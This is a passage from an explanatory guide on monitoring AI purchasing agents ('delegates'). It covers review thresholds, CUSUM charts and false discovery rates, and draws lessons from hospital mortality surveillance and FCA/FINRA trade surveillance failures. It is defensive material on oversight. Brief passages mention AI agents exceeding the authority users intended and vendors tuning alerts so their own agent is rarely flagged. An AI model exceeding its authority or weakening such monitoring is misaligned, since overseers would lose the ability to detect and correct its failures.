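At the best threshold, 1.25, a deal that only just gets flagged has a 10% chance of containing a failure, which is the break-even rate. The average across all flagged deals is higher, at 23%, because it includes deals with higher scores, such as those with a score of 3, which have a 61% chance of failure. Flagging more deals would lose money. Lowering the threshold to 1 would add 546 reviews and catch 46 more failures, a rate of 8%. The extra reviews would cost $10,900 and gain $9,200.

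To check a threshold, the principal should therefore look at the failure rate among deals just above it. In the example, 422 deals score between 1.25 and 1.5, and about 12% of them contain a failure, so they are worth reviewing. If only 3% did, the threshold would be too low, even if the overall figure looked good.

Any threshold from 1 to 1.5 gives a gain within about 5% of the maximum, so rough estimates of costs and base rates are good enough. The principal would give up much more of the gain by reviewing only deals that are more likely than not to contain a failure. That rule puts the threshold at 2.71, where reviewers would open 88 records and catch 56 failures, for a gain of just $9,500.

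### How the threshold responds to the delegate and the stakes

Each row below changes one assumption and recalculates the best threshold.

| Assumption changed | Best threshold | Reviews | Failures caught | Positive predictive value | Gain after review costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 1,307 | 300 of 500 | 23% | $33,800 |
| Base rate 2.5% | 1.73 | 512 | 102 of 250 | 20% | $10,300 |
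| Base rate 10% | 0.75 | 2,813 | 773 of 1,000 | 27% | $98,400 |
| Failure worth $50 | 2.44 | 156 | 86 of 500 | 56% | $1,200 |
| Failure worth $1,000 | 0.12 | 4,760 | 458 of 500 | 10% | $363,000 |
| Mean failure score 1 | 1.25 | 1,210 | 201 of 500 | 17% | $16,000 |
| Mean failure score 2 | 1.37 | 1,173 | 367 of 500 | 31% | $50,000 |

If the base rate halves, a deal with the same score is less likely to be a failure. Elkan proves a formula for updating the probability, which amounts to multiplying the old odds of a failure by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old base-rate odds. A deal that had a 10% chance of failure at a base rate of 5% has a 5.1% chance at 2.5%, so it is no longer worth a $20 review. The formula assumes that the distribution of scores stays the same among sound deals and among failures. An upgrade may break this assumption by removing mainly the failures that affect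 the price most.

Lowering the mean failure score from 1.5 to 1 halves the gain but barely changes the threshold. At a mean of 0.5, the gain falls to $1,900. Improving the benchmark will therefore probably help more than fine-tuning the threshold. For failures that don't affect the price, a $20 review gains only $10 on average (5% of $200) whatever the score, so the principal has to rely on event triggers. The same rule applies to these triggers, with the trigger's positive predictive value in place of *p*. An event that indicates a failure 4% of the time still justifies a $20 review if catching the failure is worth more than $500.

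Underestimating the spread can also waste reviews. If the true standard deviation for sound deals is 1.2 instead of 1, a threshold of 2 flags 454 sound deals instead of 216.

So far the example has assumed that reviewers never make mistakes. Suppose instead that they recognize 80% of failures and wrongly find fault with 5% of sound deals, and that each wrong finding costs $100 because someone changes instructions that were working. The principal should then review a deal when

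0.8 × $200 × *p* > $20 + 0.05 × $100 × (1 − *p*)

The break-even probability rises from 10% to 15%, and the best threshold rises from 1.25 to 1.56. Keeping the old threshold would gain $16,800, while using the new one would gain $19,200.

These mistakes would be hard to notice from the review results. At a threshold of 1.25, reviewers would correctly identify about 240 failures and wrongly report about 50 more. Their total of 290 is close to the 300 real failures among the flagged deals, so the measured positive predictive value would be 22% instead of the true 23%. To find the mistakes, the principal would need a second reviewer to recheck some records, including some that the first reviewer cleared.

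### Limited reviewers and unequal deals

Many principals have a fixed number of reviewers instead of a fixed price per review. If they can review only 400 of the 10,000 deals, the threshold has to be about 1.96. They would catch 162 failures, and the next deal in line would have a 24% chance of containing a failure. Reviewing it would gain about $49 and cost $20, so the principal has a reason to pay for more reviews.

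When review capacity is fixed, targeting can appear to improve as the delegate gets worse. If the base rate of failures doubled to 10%, the threshold would have to rise to 2.15 to keep the number of reviews at 400. Positive predictive value would rise from 40% to 64%, but missed failures would more than double, from 338 to 742. A principal with a fixed budget should therefore track how many deals exceed a constant score as well as how many reviews find a failure.

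England's healthcare regulator had the same constraint when it chose hospitals to inspect. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that used data to direct a set number of inspections each year. Inspectors visited a proportion of the organizations that seemed most at risk and a random sample of the others.

Deals also differ in size. In Elkan's credit card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, while refusing a legitimate one costs it about $20 whatever the amount. With Elkan's illustrative figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%.

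A negotiation threshold should fall with deal size for the same reason. If catching a failure is worth 10% of the price and reviews still cost $20, the best thresholds are as follows:

| Price of the deal | Value of catching a failure | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $50 | 2.44 |
| $2,000 | $200 | 1.25 |
| $10,000 | $1,000 | 0.12 |

Above $4,000, even a deal picked at random is worth reviewing, since a 5% chance of gaining $400 covers the $20 cost. For these deals, the score is mainly useful for identifying those good enough to skip. If capacity is limited, reviewers should rank deals by *pV* instead of by score. They should review a $10,000 deal with a 5% chance of failure before a $2,000 deal with a 20% chance, because the expected gain is $50 for the first and $40 for the second.

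Under these assumptions, no deal below $200 is worth reviewing, whatever its score. But a delegate that makes thousands of small purchases can lose as much as one that makes a few large ones, so the principal also needs to look at many deals together.

### Losses too small to see in one deal

Suppose a software update makes a delegate concede slightly too early, which worsens its average score by 0.3. For the laptop in the earlier example, where the standard deviation is $27.30, that adds about $8 to each purchase, or $82,000 over 10,000 purchases. A threshold of 1.25 would flag 17% of the delegate's deals instead of 11%, so reviewers would get about 12 flags in 69 deals instead of 7. Most of the flagged records would look ordinary.

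Averaging the scores reveals the change because luck mostly cancels out. The average of *n* independent scores has a standard deviation of 1/√*n*. Suppose the principal accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm from an unchanged delegate and wants an 80% chance of detecting the shift. The number of deals it needs is

*n* = [(1.645 + 0.842) ÷ 0.3]² ≈ 69

The two numbers in the brackets are the points on the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. With 69 deals, the principal should raise an alarm if the average score exceeds 0.20. The number of deals needed is inversely proportional to the square of the shift, so detecting a shift half as large, 0.15, would take 275 deals.

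A principal can't keep repeating this test until it raises an alarm. If the principal tests every new block of 69 deals, an unchanged delegate has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of setting off at least one alarm in ten blocks. Repeating an ordinary test on the growing total after every deal is worse, since chance alone will eventually produce an alarm. The statistician Klim McPherson warned doctors about the same problem in clinical trials. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article* reports that his two-page note included a table of stricter cut-offs for researchers who wanted to examine their data more than once.

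### The cumulative sum chart

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is designed for continuous checking. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for monitoring industrial production. In the version that Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe, the principal first chooses the size of shift it wants to detect, *d*. After each deal with score *z*, it updates a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and [old total + *d* × (*z* − *d*/2)]

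Each score adds to the total the logarithm of how many times more likely that score is after a shift of *d* than without one, so the total measures the accumulated evidence for a shift. The total rises when a score is above *d*/2 and falls when it is below. The chart signals when the total reaches a limit.

Six deals are enough to show how it works. With *d* = 1, each deal adds its score minus 0.5:

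| Deal | Score | Change | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.8 | +1.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.1 | +0.6 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 1.9 | +1.4 | 3.3 |

A limit of 3 produces a signal after the sixth deal, although no single score reached 2. The total was last at zero after deal 3, so a reviewer should start with deals 4 to 6. In practice, a run of three deals would often be bad luck.

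The total has a floor of zero so that a delegate cannot build up credit. Without the floor, each ordinary deal would lower the total by 0.045 on average when *d* = 0.3, so 500 of them would take it to about −22. A delegate that then got worse by 0.3 would need another 500 deals just to return to zero.

Raising the limit makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. For a chart designed to detect a shift of 0.3, a standard approximation gives these averages:

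| Limit | Deals between false alarms | Deals to detect a 0.3 shift |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 540 | 53 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 75 |
| 5 | 4,500 | 97 |

Testing separate blocks of 69 deals would give a false alarm every 1,380 deals and take 86 deals on average to detect the shift, even if the shift began at the start of a block. The chart with a limit of 4 gives fewer false alarms and detects the shift sooner.

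The cost rule also helps in choosing the limit. Suppose investigating an alarm means reading 20 records at $20 each. Moving the limit from 4 to 5 avoids about four false alarms in every 10,000 deals, which saves $1,600. It also delays each real detection by 22 deals, which costs about $180 at $8 a laptop. The higher limit is better unless the delegate deteriorates about nine or more times in 10,000 deals.

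A chart works best for shifts near the size it was designed for. If a principal designed the chart for a shift of *d* = 1 and set the limit to give a false alarm every 1,600 deals, it would detect a shift of 1 in about 11 deals but need about 136 to detect a shift of 0.3. Spiegelhalter and colleagues report that the English surveillance system used *d* = 2. They think simple limits on individual results are enough for shifts larger than about 3.

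Researchers have begun to use these methods on AI agents. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM alarms to measures of how surprising an agent's behavior is while it works. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes another sequential test. A program scores an agent's work after each step, and the test calculates how many times more likely the scores so far are for an unsuccessful run than for a successful one. If the score distributions are known, a successful run has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a ratio of 20, however often someone checks.

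The same kind of ratio suits the trial of a new delegate, who fails if the ratio reaches 20 to 1. A delegate that is worse by 0.3 from its first deal should fail after about 67 deals, while a sound delegate would have at most a 5% chance of ever failing. But this test has no floor at zero, so good early results can offset later bad ones and make it slow to detect changes. A principal could use it for approval and then switch to a CUSUM.

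### Changes that are not the delegate's fault

A chart detects a change in results, which can have many causes. If laptop prices rise by 2% and the principal doesn't update the expected price, every purchase will look 0.4 standard deviations worse, and the chart will soon signal. Scores from deals with the same supplier can also move together, which makes false alarms more common than calculated. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends methods that allow for this dependence and warns that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for agents that learn or drift.

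Spiegelhalter and colleagues compare each hospital organization with its own past and with other organizations. A principal can compare delegates the same way. If all the delegates that buy laptops seem to get worse at the same time, the principal should first suspect the benchmark or a shared update.

A baseline can be a product of luck. English hospitals once had to reduce certain infections relative to the number they recorded in a single year. Taunton and Somerset had 37 cases in an earlier year and 23 in the baseline year. It then had 40, 41 and 38, which was close to the earlier number, but it missed its target all three years. A delegate whose baseline happened to come from a few weeks of easy sellers would have the same problem. Continuously updating the baseline isn't a safe remedy, because it can hide a gradual decline, as Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) point out in *Monitoring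 surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*.

### Heart surgery and Harold Shipman

Steiner and colleagues adapted the CUSUM to surgery, where patients' chances of survival vary widely. They used data from 6,994 operations on adults at a British heart surgery center from 1992 to 1998. From the first two years of data, they estimated that the risk of dying within 30 days ranged from 2.5% for the healthiest patients to 86% for the sickest.

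Their chart looks for a doubling of the odds of death. For a patient whose estimated risk is *p*, it adds

- ln[2 ÷ (1 + *p*)] if the patient dies
- ln[1 ÷ (1 + *p*)] if the patient survives

The death of a patient with a 2.5% risk adds 0.67, while survival subtracts 0.02. For a much sicker patient, death adds 0.26 and survival subtracts 0.43. A principal could monitor refunds the same way, giving more weight to a refund for a product that customers seldom return than to one for clothing.

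With a limit of 4.5, the chart would give a false alarm about once every 9,600 patients, or nine years at that center, and would detect a doubling in the odds of death after 215 patients on average. A chart that added up observed minus expected deaths would take 485 patients to detect the same change at the same false alarm rate.

Without adjustment for patients' risk, the charts indicated that trainees were unusually good and that one experienced surgeon was unusually bad. But trainees operated on easier cases and handed over to a senior surgeon if serious difficulties arose. With the adjustment, both signals disappeared. Shortfall scores adjust for the supplier for the same reason.

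Two scandals made British authorities take these methods seriously. In 1999 the public inquiry into children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary commissioned a team from Imperial College London to analyze the results. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018), the analysis confirmed serious concerns and showed that routine hospital records could help identify poor care. In 2003 Spiegelhalter and other researchers retrospectively applied risk-adjusted sequential tests to data from Bristol and data on the patients of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered more than 200 people.

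Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, report that such a test could in theory have detected Shipman at the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest. By then he had killed more than 60 people. The test was possible only in hindsight, because nobody had collected death rates for individual doctors.

Shipman's later figures show why accumulating evidence helps. According to Plus Magazine's *Could maths have caught Shipman?*, in the early 1990s about ten more of his patients died each year than expected, an excess of 1.7 standard deviations. A yearly threshold of 2 standard deviations would often have missed this. A CUSUM with *d* = 2 would have added 2 × (1.7 − 1), or 1.4, in an average year and passed a limit of 3 in the third year. By 1998 the excess was nearly 40 deaths, or 6.6 standard deviations, which is above any reasonable threshold.

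The same method also flagged innocent doctors. When the Imperial team applied it to 1,009 family doctors for 1993 to 1999, 12 charts signaled, and one was Shipman's. The other 11 doctors had many patients in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. A positive predictive value of 1 in 12 may be acceptable for finding a murderer, but only if the investigation starts with discreet questions. At the same rate, monitoring all 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales would have produced about 320 signals.

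### Watching many delegates at once

A company may want separate charts for each delegate, product category and region. If 100 charts each give a false alarm every 1,600 deals, there will be a false alarm on one of them about every 16 deals per chart. Raising the limit from 4 to about 8.5 would bring this back to one false alarm every 1,600 deals per chart, but detecting a shift of 0.3 would then take about 175 deals instead of 75.

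England's hospital regulator faced this problem on a much larger scale. It could monitor about 1,200 patient groups in each of 160 hospital organizations, or around 200,000 charts. Because avoiding every false alarm was unrealistic, Spiegelhalter and colleagues aimed to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. They found that keeping it below 10% usually meant raising an alarm at a probability of about 0.001, and they fixed the threshold there because thresholds that changed with the data were hard to explain.

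The system produced about 30 alerts a quarter. Staff checked each one for recording errors and unusual patients before contacting the hospital. Of 85 alerts between August 2007 and July 2008, they pursued 42. This first check takes little work, so a false alarm wastes less effort, which justifies a lower threshold than if every alert led to a full investigation.

Cecil and colleagues estimate the number of false alarms in Imperial College's parallel system by multiplying 135 hospital organizations by 122 patient groups and an annual false alarm rate of 0.1%, which gives about 17 a year. Over the three years they studied, up to 49 of 255 alerts, or 19%, could have been due to chance. The system adjusts each limit to the number of patients to keep the false alarm rate the same everywhere. A principal would have to do the same for delegates with different numbers of deals, since a chart that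 gets more data has more opportunities for a false alarm.

Chance also makes it hard to judge whether an investigation helped. Cecil and colleagues found that the risk of death fell by 61% on average in the nine months after an alert. But hospitals get alerts when their results are unusually bad, and some would have improved anyway. A delegate's scores are likewise likely to recover after an alarm even if the principal changes nothing. The principal could better test whether a correction works by applying it to only some of the flagged delegates at first and comparing them with the rest.

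A long average time between false alarms doesn't make any particular alarm trustworthy. In *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) prove this for the extreme case in which no delegate has changed. A principal that waits for the first alarm will then report only false changes, even if the alarm takes 10,000 deals to arrive. How reliable alarms are depends on how often delegates deteriorate. If that happens once every 16,000 deals and false alarms occur every 1,600, only about 1 alarm in 11 is real.

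Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose limiting the error in proportion to how long the monitoring lasts. Suppose the principal watches 100 delegates for up to 400 deals each and wants a false discovery rate of at most 5%, whenever it decides to stop. If the evidence is strong against only one delegate, it must reach 800,000 to 1 before the principal can report that delegate. If it is strong against ten at the same time, the requirement for each falls to 80,000 to 1, because one mistake among ten reports is a smaller share. On the logarithmic scale of the CUSUM, these thresholds are 13.6 and 11.3.

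With limits that high, a shift of 0.3 would take roughly 300 deals to detect for one delegate and 250 if ten changed together. That wait may be reasonable before suspending a delegate or accusing a vendor, but it is too long for deciding whether to read 20 records. For that decision, the principal can use a lower limit and accept more false alarms. Pooling deals speeds up detection further when many delegates run on the same model. If an update made each of 100 such delegates worse by 0.3, the 69 deals needed to detect the change could come from a single round of trading.

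## Keeping alerts calibrated: the experience of trading surveillance

A threshold is useful only while the right deals are checked against it and it still suits them. Banks and brokers have long experience of both conditions failing. The law requires them to monitor their customers' and employees' trading for market abuse, mainly insider dealing (trading on confidential information) and manipulation (creating a false impression of supply, demand or price). Regulators examine their monitoring systems and publish many of the faults they find.

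### From an order to a report

Surveillance starts with data on every order and trade, including orders that customers changed or canceled. Software tests the data against scenarios, each of which describes one kind of abuse. For example, an insider dealing scenario might cover purchases made up to 10 days before an announcement that raised the price by at least 8%. The firm can adjust parameters such as the 10 days and the 8%. If a trade meets every condition in a scenario, the software raises an alert.

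An analyst then looks for innocent explanations, such as a customer who buys the same share every month, and either closes the alert or escalates it. A British firm that reasonably suspects abuse must send a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR) to the markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The FCA's newsletter *Market Watch 69* (2022) reminds firms that they may have to report an employee before finishing their own investigation. A principal with strong early evidence against a delegate could likewise suspend its authority before the review is complete.

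Insider dealing alerts are upper-tailed, because they flag results that look too good. FINRA, the body that oversees American brokerage firms, monitors all US trading in stocks, options and bonds around major company news. In FINRA's *Insider Trading Detection* (2024), two of its managers explain how investigators narrow millions of trades down to the most suspicious accounts, then look for a connection between each trader and someone who knew the news early. An investigation takes about six to eight months, and the program made more than 450 referrals to other regulators in 2023.

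One case began with a trader, Tyler Loudon, who made $1.76 million on shares of TravelCenters of America when BP announced that it would buy the company. The profit didn't show whether he had been lucky or dishonest. FINRA asked BP about the role that Loudon's wife, a BP lawyer, had played in the deal. She asked him why FINRA was interested in her work, and according to the Securities and Exchange Commission's complaint, he immediately confessed to trading on what he had learned while she worked from home.

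A price far from the market can also lead to an inquiry. American bond dealers generally have to measure their mark-ups against the prevailing market price, and software can flag the largest. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) criticizes dealers that did not follow up on the trades their software flagged, and dealers that judged fairness by a fixed percentage without looking at the circumstances of the trade.

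### How many alerts lead to anything

Australia's markets regulator, ASIC, counted 19,255 trading alerts, 102 inquiries and 31 referrals for further investigation in the second half of 2013. In the next six months, it counted 17,091 alerts, 122 inquiries and 21 referrals. Over the year, there was one inquiry for about every 160 alerts and one referral for about every 700. Some inquiries may have started with a tip-off instead of an alert, in which case even fewer alerts led to inquiries.

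Banks' own systems produce many more alerts. Informa Connect's *Market abuse and surveillance* (2019), an article by the consultancy PwC about its own survey, reports that 17 banks generated over 40 million alerts in a year from trades and electronic messages. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the banks generated 11 million alerts and filed one STOR for every 12,000. PwC calls the other 99.99% false positives. That overstates the waste, because an alert can be worth investigating without warranting a report to the regulator, and analysts may have closed some alerts wrongly.

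In this field, a false-positive rate usually means the share of alerts that turn out to be false, or 1 minus the positive predictive value. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) reports that this rate is often above 95% in money-laundering monitoring, a related field. Recent figures for trading are vague. A survey by the surveillance vendor Eventus and the research firm Datos Insights found only that 70% of respondents from 20 banks and broker-dealers had rates above 25% (Lambert, *Survey Sees Compliance “Alert Fatigue”*, 2025).

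The FCA received 3,806 STORs in 2025, and 3,124 of them concerned insider dealing. This may be because a profit from trading before news is an easy outcome to search for, or because insider dealing is more common than market manipulation.

A second filter can cut the number of alerts that people have to read. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) describes a model that scored the alerts from a bank's fixed rules. It removed 80% of the false alerts and kept over 90% of the true ones. If 40 out of 1,000 alerts were true, such a filter would leave about 36 true alerts and 192 false ones, raising the positive predictive value from 4% to 16%. It would also discard about four true cases that the rules had caught.

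Language models on their own may not be the best choice for this job. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) found that the models it tested were not competitive at predicting which alerts mattered. They were more useful as part of a system that supplied them with evidence and checked their reasoning.

### Settings that don't suit the trade

The FCA found that some firms applied the same price-movement threshold to small companies' shares, large companies' shares, government bonds and corporate bonds, although the size of a notable movement differs greatly between them. A threshold low enough to catch notable movements in a government bond sets off constant alerts for a small company's shares, while one high enough to avoid those alerts may never flag the bond.

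A principal would make the same mistake by reviewing every purchase that costs 5% more than expected. Suppose a delegate makes 1,000 sound purchases of each of three products, whose prices vary by different amounts:

| | Phones | Laptops | Used cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard deviation of price gaps** | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| **Sound deals flagged at 5% above the expected price** | 6 | 159 | 309 |
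| **Sound deals flagged at a shortfall score of 2** | 23 | 23 | 23 |

The shortfall score solves this problem as long as someone keeps the standard deviations up to date. It doesn't help with other parameters, such as how long to watch for refunds.

Copying settings from elsewhere is also risky. Appiah (2022), in *A Closer Look at “Effective” Surveillance*, cites a warning in the FCA's Market Watch 56 that vendors' default settings and competitors' average settings or alert numbers won't necessarily satisfy the law. A firm whose customers are riskier than its competitors' should expect more alerts. For a principal, the risk is greater if one vendor supplies both the delegate and the alerts, because the vendor has a reason to choose defaults that rarely flag its own delegate.

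Appiah, who works for Eventus, adds that some firms adjust parameters to reduce the number of alerts, for instance because they lack staff to review them. In the earlier example of 10,000 deals, raising the threshold from 1.25 to 1.5 increases the positive predictive value, which can look like an improvement, but leaves the principal about $1,500 worse off. A principal that can't afford more reviewers may have to accept this loss, but it should record that as the reason for the higher threshold, so that nobody later takes the threshold as evidence that the excluded deals were safe.

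The FCA also found a small number of firms whose insider dealing alerts covered only the 24 hours before inside information became public. Companies can negotiate a takeover for months, so an insider could buy shares a week before the announcement without triggering an alert. A principal would leave a similar gap if it checked for refunds only in the first week after each purchase when buyers have 30 days to return goods.

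A good alert doesn't help if the analyst closes it for a bad reason. Some firms escalated alerts only if they found an obvious link between the customer and the source of the information. The FCA pointed out that the lack of such a link isn't necessarily enough to close an alert. Other firms told analysts to look for signs of market abuse but gave no guidance on what the signs were.

### Alerts that fail without anyone noticing

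The FCA's *Market Watch 79* (2024) describes faults that went undetected for years at three unnamed firms. Firm A bought a system that needed both a large price movement and a news story to raise an insider dealing alert. The news feed was inactive, so the system raised no such alerts for over three years. The firm found out only when the FCA asked about suspicious trading that the firm had not reported.

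Firm B wrote its own scenario for corporate bonds, which was supposed to raise an alert if the price moved by a certain amount within a set period after a trade. Because of a coding mistake, it also required the firm to have traded the bond on the day the price moved. This made little difference for frequently traded bonds. But if a customer bought a rarely traded bond and its price jumped two days later, there would be no alert unless the firm also traded it on the day of the jump. The scenario still produced a reasonable number of good alerts, some of which led to STORs, so the firm believed it was working. The firm discovered the mistake when trading staff reported a concern and the compliance team found no matching alert.

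Firm C let some customers connect directly to a trading venue. It believed its surveillance system received their orders through a separate feed, but for several years the system did not. Alerts about the firm's other trades gave it false reassurance.

Appiah reports that the FCA has suggested watching for changes in the frequency of alerts. If a trigger normally produces five independent alerts a month, the chance of a month with none is e^(−5), or about 0.7%, so a month without alerts should prompt a check. For a trigger that fires once a year, a month without alerts is almost no evidence of a fault. This method could have exposed the fault at Firm A but probably not those at Firms B and C, where alerts kept arriving.

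JPMorgan had a problem similar to Firm C's on a much larger scale. In 2021, while connecting to a new exchange, the bank discovered gaps in its surveillance of other exchanges. The OCC (2024), a US banking regulator, found that the bank had failed to monitor billions of instances of trading activity on at least 30 venues. The CFTC (2024), which regulates US derivatives markets, found that on one American exchange alone the bank had missed billions of order messages from 2014 to 2021. According to JPMorgan, most of these messages came from three large algorithmic trading firms.

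The bank had a quarterly process to check that some of its surveillance data were complete. The process left out data that came straight from exchanges, because the bank assumed they were from a "golden source" and needed no testing.

The OCC announced a $250 million penalty against JPMorgan on March 14, 2024, for lapses in trade surveillance. The Federal Reserve's related fine was nearly $98.2 million, according to Compliance Week's *JPMorgan fined $348M by OCC, Fed over trade surveillance lapses*. On May 23, the CFTC imposed a $200 million penalty but agreed to offset $100 million of it against the bank's payments to the other two regulators, so the total was about $448 million. The OCC also ordered the bank to hire an independent assessor and to seek the OCC's non-objection before adding new trading venues.

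Few firms seem to test for this kind of fault as carefully as they test their thresholds. In 2023 the FCA reviewed how nine investment banks tested their alerts for front running, in which a trader trades ahead of a customer's order they know about. Most had formal procedures and ran some kind of test every year. The tests could cover a scenario's parameters, logic, code or data, but about half the banks concentrated on parameters. Better parameters would not have fixed the faults at Firms A, B and C or at JPMorgan. The review was small and covered only one type of alert, so other alerts may be better tested.

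### Surveillance that uses machine learning

Recent guidance mostly applies existing duties to the new tools. In *Composing the future*, the FCA welcomes AI in surveillance and says it cares about outcomes, governance and resilience rather than specific tools. In 2024 it hosted an event where firms tested AI models to reduce false alarms and detect complex abuse. Its priorities for 2026 are more basic. According to Deane's *FCA wholesale markets report*, the regulator is concerned about poor data, high volumes of alerts without useful intelligence, and weak governance of surveillance models.

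FINRA suggests that firms using generative AI store its prompts and outputs, record which version they used and when, and have people check the results regularly. It also notes that AI agents may exceed the authority the user intended and take many steps that are hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to track an agent's actions and decisions, where to require human oversight, and how to limit what the agent can do. These suggestions suit a negotiating delegate almost as well as a trading firm's software, though they are not new rules.

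Retraining a learned model can change what its scores mean, so the principal should recalculate the threshold afterwards, even if the delegate hasn't changed.

### Best execution

A broker's duty to its own customer is closer to what a delegate owes its principal. Under FINRA's best-execution rule, a broker must use reasonable diligence to find the best market for a security and trade there, so that the customer gets as favorable a price as conditions allow. Because the duty is to be diligent, a poor price is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a breach.

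Suppose a customer buys 500 shares at $20.06 each when another exchange seems to have been offering them at $20.01. An exception report, which lists trades outside set limits, could flag the $25 difference. A reviewer would look at how the broker routed the order. The cheaper offer might have been for only 100 shares, or might have disappeared before the order could reach it. But the routing software might also have skipped that exchange, or the broker might have preferred a trading firm that pays it for orders.

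FINRA recommends exception reports and regular reviews of their thresholds. For the related duty to execute orders fully and promptly, it advises firms to use industry statistics alongside their own data. This is compatible with the FCA's warning about copying competitors, because a firm can learn from industry figures what performance is achievable but still has to decide what its own risks require.

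A broker that doesn't review every order must also conduct "regular and rigorous" reviews of its results. FINRA recommends that these reviews happen at least quarterly and consider markets where the broker sends no orders. If the broker could do better elsewhere, it should change its routing or be able to justify keeping it. A delegate that always buys from the same three suppliers needs a similar check, because a score that adjusts for the supplier won't show that a fourth supplier charges less.

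Just as a broker may be paid for sending orders to particular firms, a delegate's provider might earn commission from some sellers, so the principal should compare the prices the delegate accepts from those sellers with those it accepts from others. A broker that passes an order to another firm is still bound by its duty, and must either conduct its own review or periodically examine the other firm's results and reasoning. A company that rents a delegate from a vendor should ask for enough data to do the same.

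### A maintenance routine for delegates

A principal could start with the following schedule and adjust it to the number of deals and the money at stake.

| Check | When | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the monitor's records with payments and requests | Daily | Deals that never reach the monitor |
| Run seeded test cases | Weekly and after every change | A dead feed or a coding mistake |
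| Compare the number of alerts with the usual number | Weekly | A trigger that has stopped working or fires too often |
| Read some deals just below the threshold | Quarterly | A threshold that is too high |
| Recalculate thresholds for each deal type | Quarterly and after large market changes | Outdated prices or standard deviations |

The records for the first check should come from a system that the delegate doesn't control. Suppose the payment system shows 2,000 purchases and the monitor has 1,940. The gap is only 3%, but if all 60 missing purchases came through one marketplace, nobody is monitoring that marketplace. The principal should therefore compare the totals for each marketplace, supplier and version of the delegate, and shouldn't exempt any source because it seems reliable. Failed negotiations leave no payment, so the principal has to match them against the requests it gave the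 delegate.

A seeded test case is an artificial deal with a known fault. It should enter the system where real records do, because a case fed directly into the alert software would not have revealed JPMorgan's missing data. Each trigger needs at least one case that should set it off and one that falls just short of doing so. The circumstances of the cases should also vary. At Firm B, a test with a popular bond would probably have passed, but a test with a bond that nobody traded on the day its price moved would have failed.

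For a delegate, good test cases include a sale that meets the principal's old minimum but not the new one, a price in a foreign currency, and the same item promised on two marketplaces. The principal must be able to remove these cases from its payments and averages, but the alert software should have no way to recognize them.

Reading deals that score just below the threshold is a way to check whether the threshold is set correctly. In the example with a threshold of 1.25, reading a random sample of 50 deals scoring between 1 and 1.25 would cost $1,000 and reveal about four failures, slightly fewer than the five needed to cover the cost. If there were ten, the threshold would almost certainly be too high, because chance alone would produce that many less than 1% of the time. This sample provides little information about deals with ordinary scores, which need a separate search.

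The FCA encourages firms to tailor their alerts but warns that this can make faults in individual alerts more likely. Setting separate thresholds for each deal type carries the same risk and requires more testing, since ten deal types with five triggers each have 50 combinations. It makes sense to give a deal type its own thresholds only if its prices vary differently from those of other types or its failures cost a different amount.

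Before changing a setting, the principal should run the old and new versions on the same past deals and read a sample of those that gain or lose a flag. The change log should record the date, the old and new settings, the reason, the expected effect on the number of alerts and the results of the seeded cases. It should also cover changes to the delegate's model and instructions, the price data and any connected system, since an update to a product catalog could accidentally break a trigger. If alerts double overnight, the principal can see what changed that day.

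Someone other than the person who works through the alerts should approve each change. One approver may be enough, because the FCA found that some firms' multi-step approvals took significant time and questioned whether they were effective.

### Deals without a public price

A broker can compare a trade in a popular share with public prices from the same moment, and the regulator FINRA also has data on the full life of an order across different markets. A principal usually sees only its own deals and doesn't know what a supplier charged anyone else. But it can keep a complete record of how its delegate negotiated, while FINRA's investigators have to piece together who knew what from trading data, public sources and requests to companies.

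Rarely traded bonds have less price information than shares but more than bespoke deals. To find the prevailing market price, a US dealer normally starts with what it recently paid or received for the bond. If that price is out of date, the dealer has to work through other evidence in a set order. FINRA criticizes dealers that rely on a few quotations without considering recent trades between dealers or with institutions. It also expects written procedures for securities with limited price information.

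A principal could set its own order of benchmarks in advance. It might start with its last purchase of the same item, then use recent sales of similar items, then competing quotes, and finally an estimate of the seller's costs. A fixed order prevents anyone from choosing the benchmark that makes a particular deal look good.

Even the best available benchmark may be too imprecise for a bespoke deal, such as a contract to write software. If the standard deviation is 25% of the expected price, a supplier could overcharge by 30% and the shortfall score would be only 1.2. On a contract with an expected price of $40,000, the principal could lose $12,000 without the score reaching a threshold of 1.25. For such contracts, the principal would do better to rely on event triggers and review the largest deals whatever their scores. Competing bids would also help, although bids for bespoke work often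 differ in what they include.

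## Reviewing a flagged negotiation

A flag is a reason to open the record of a negotiation. The reviewer then has to establish what the delegate did, whether that met the standard it owed the principal, and why the deal turned out as it did. It helps to take these questions in order, because a reviewer who starts by asking why the price was bad has already partly assumed that someone is to blame.

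### Securing the record

The first job is to copy the record before anything changes it, since sellers take down listings and AI companies retire old models. The copy should contain:

- the principal's instructions, with the time of every later change
- all messages between the delegate, the principal and the counterparty
- each tool call, such as a price search or a payment, and what came back, including errors
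- the prices and other information available at each step
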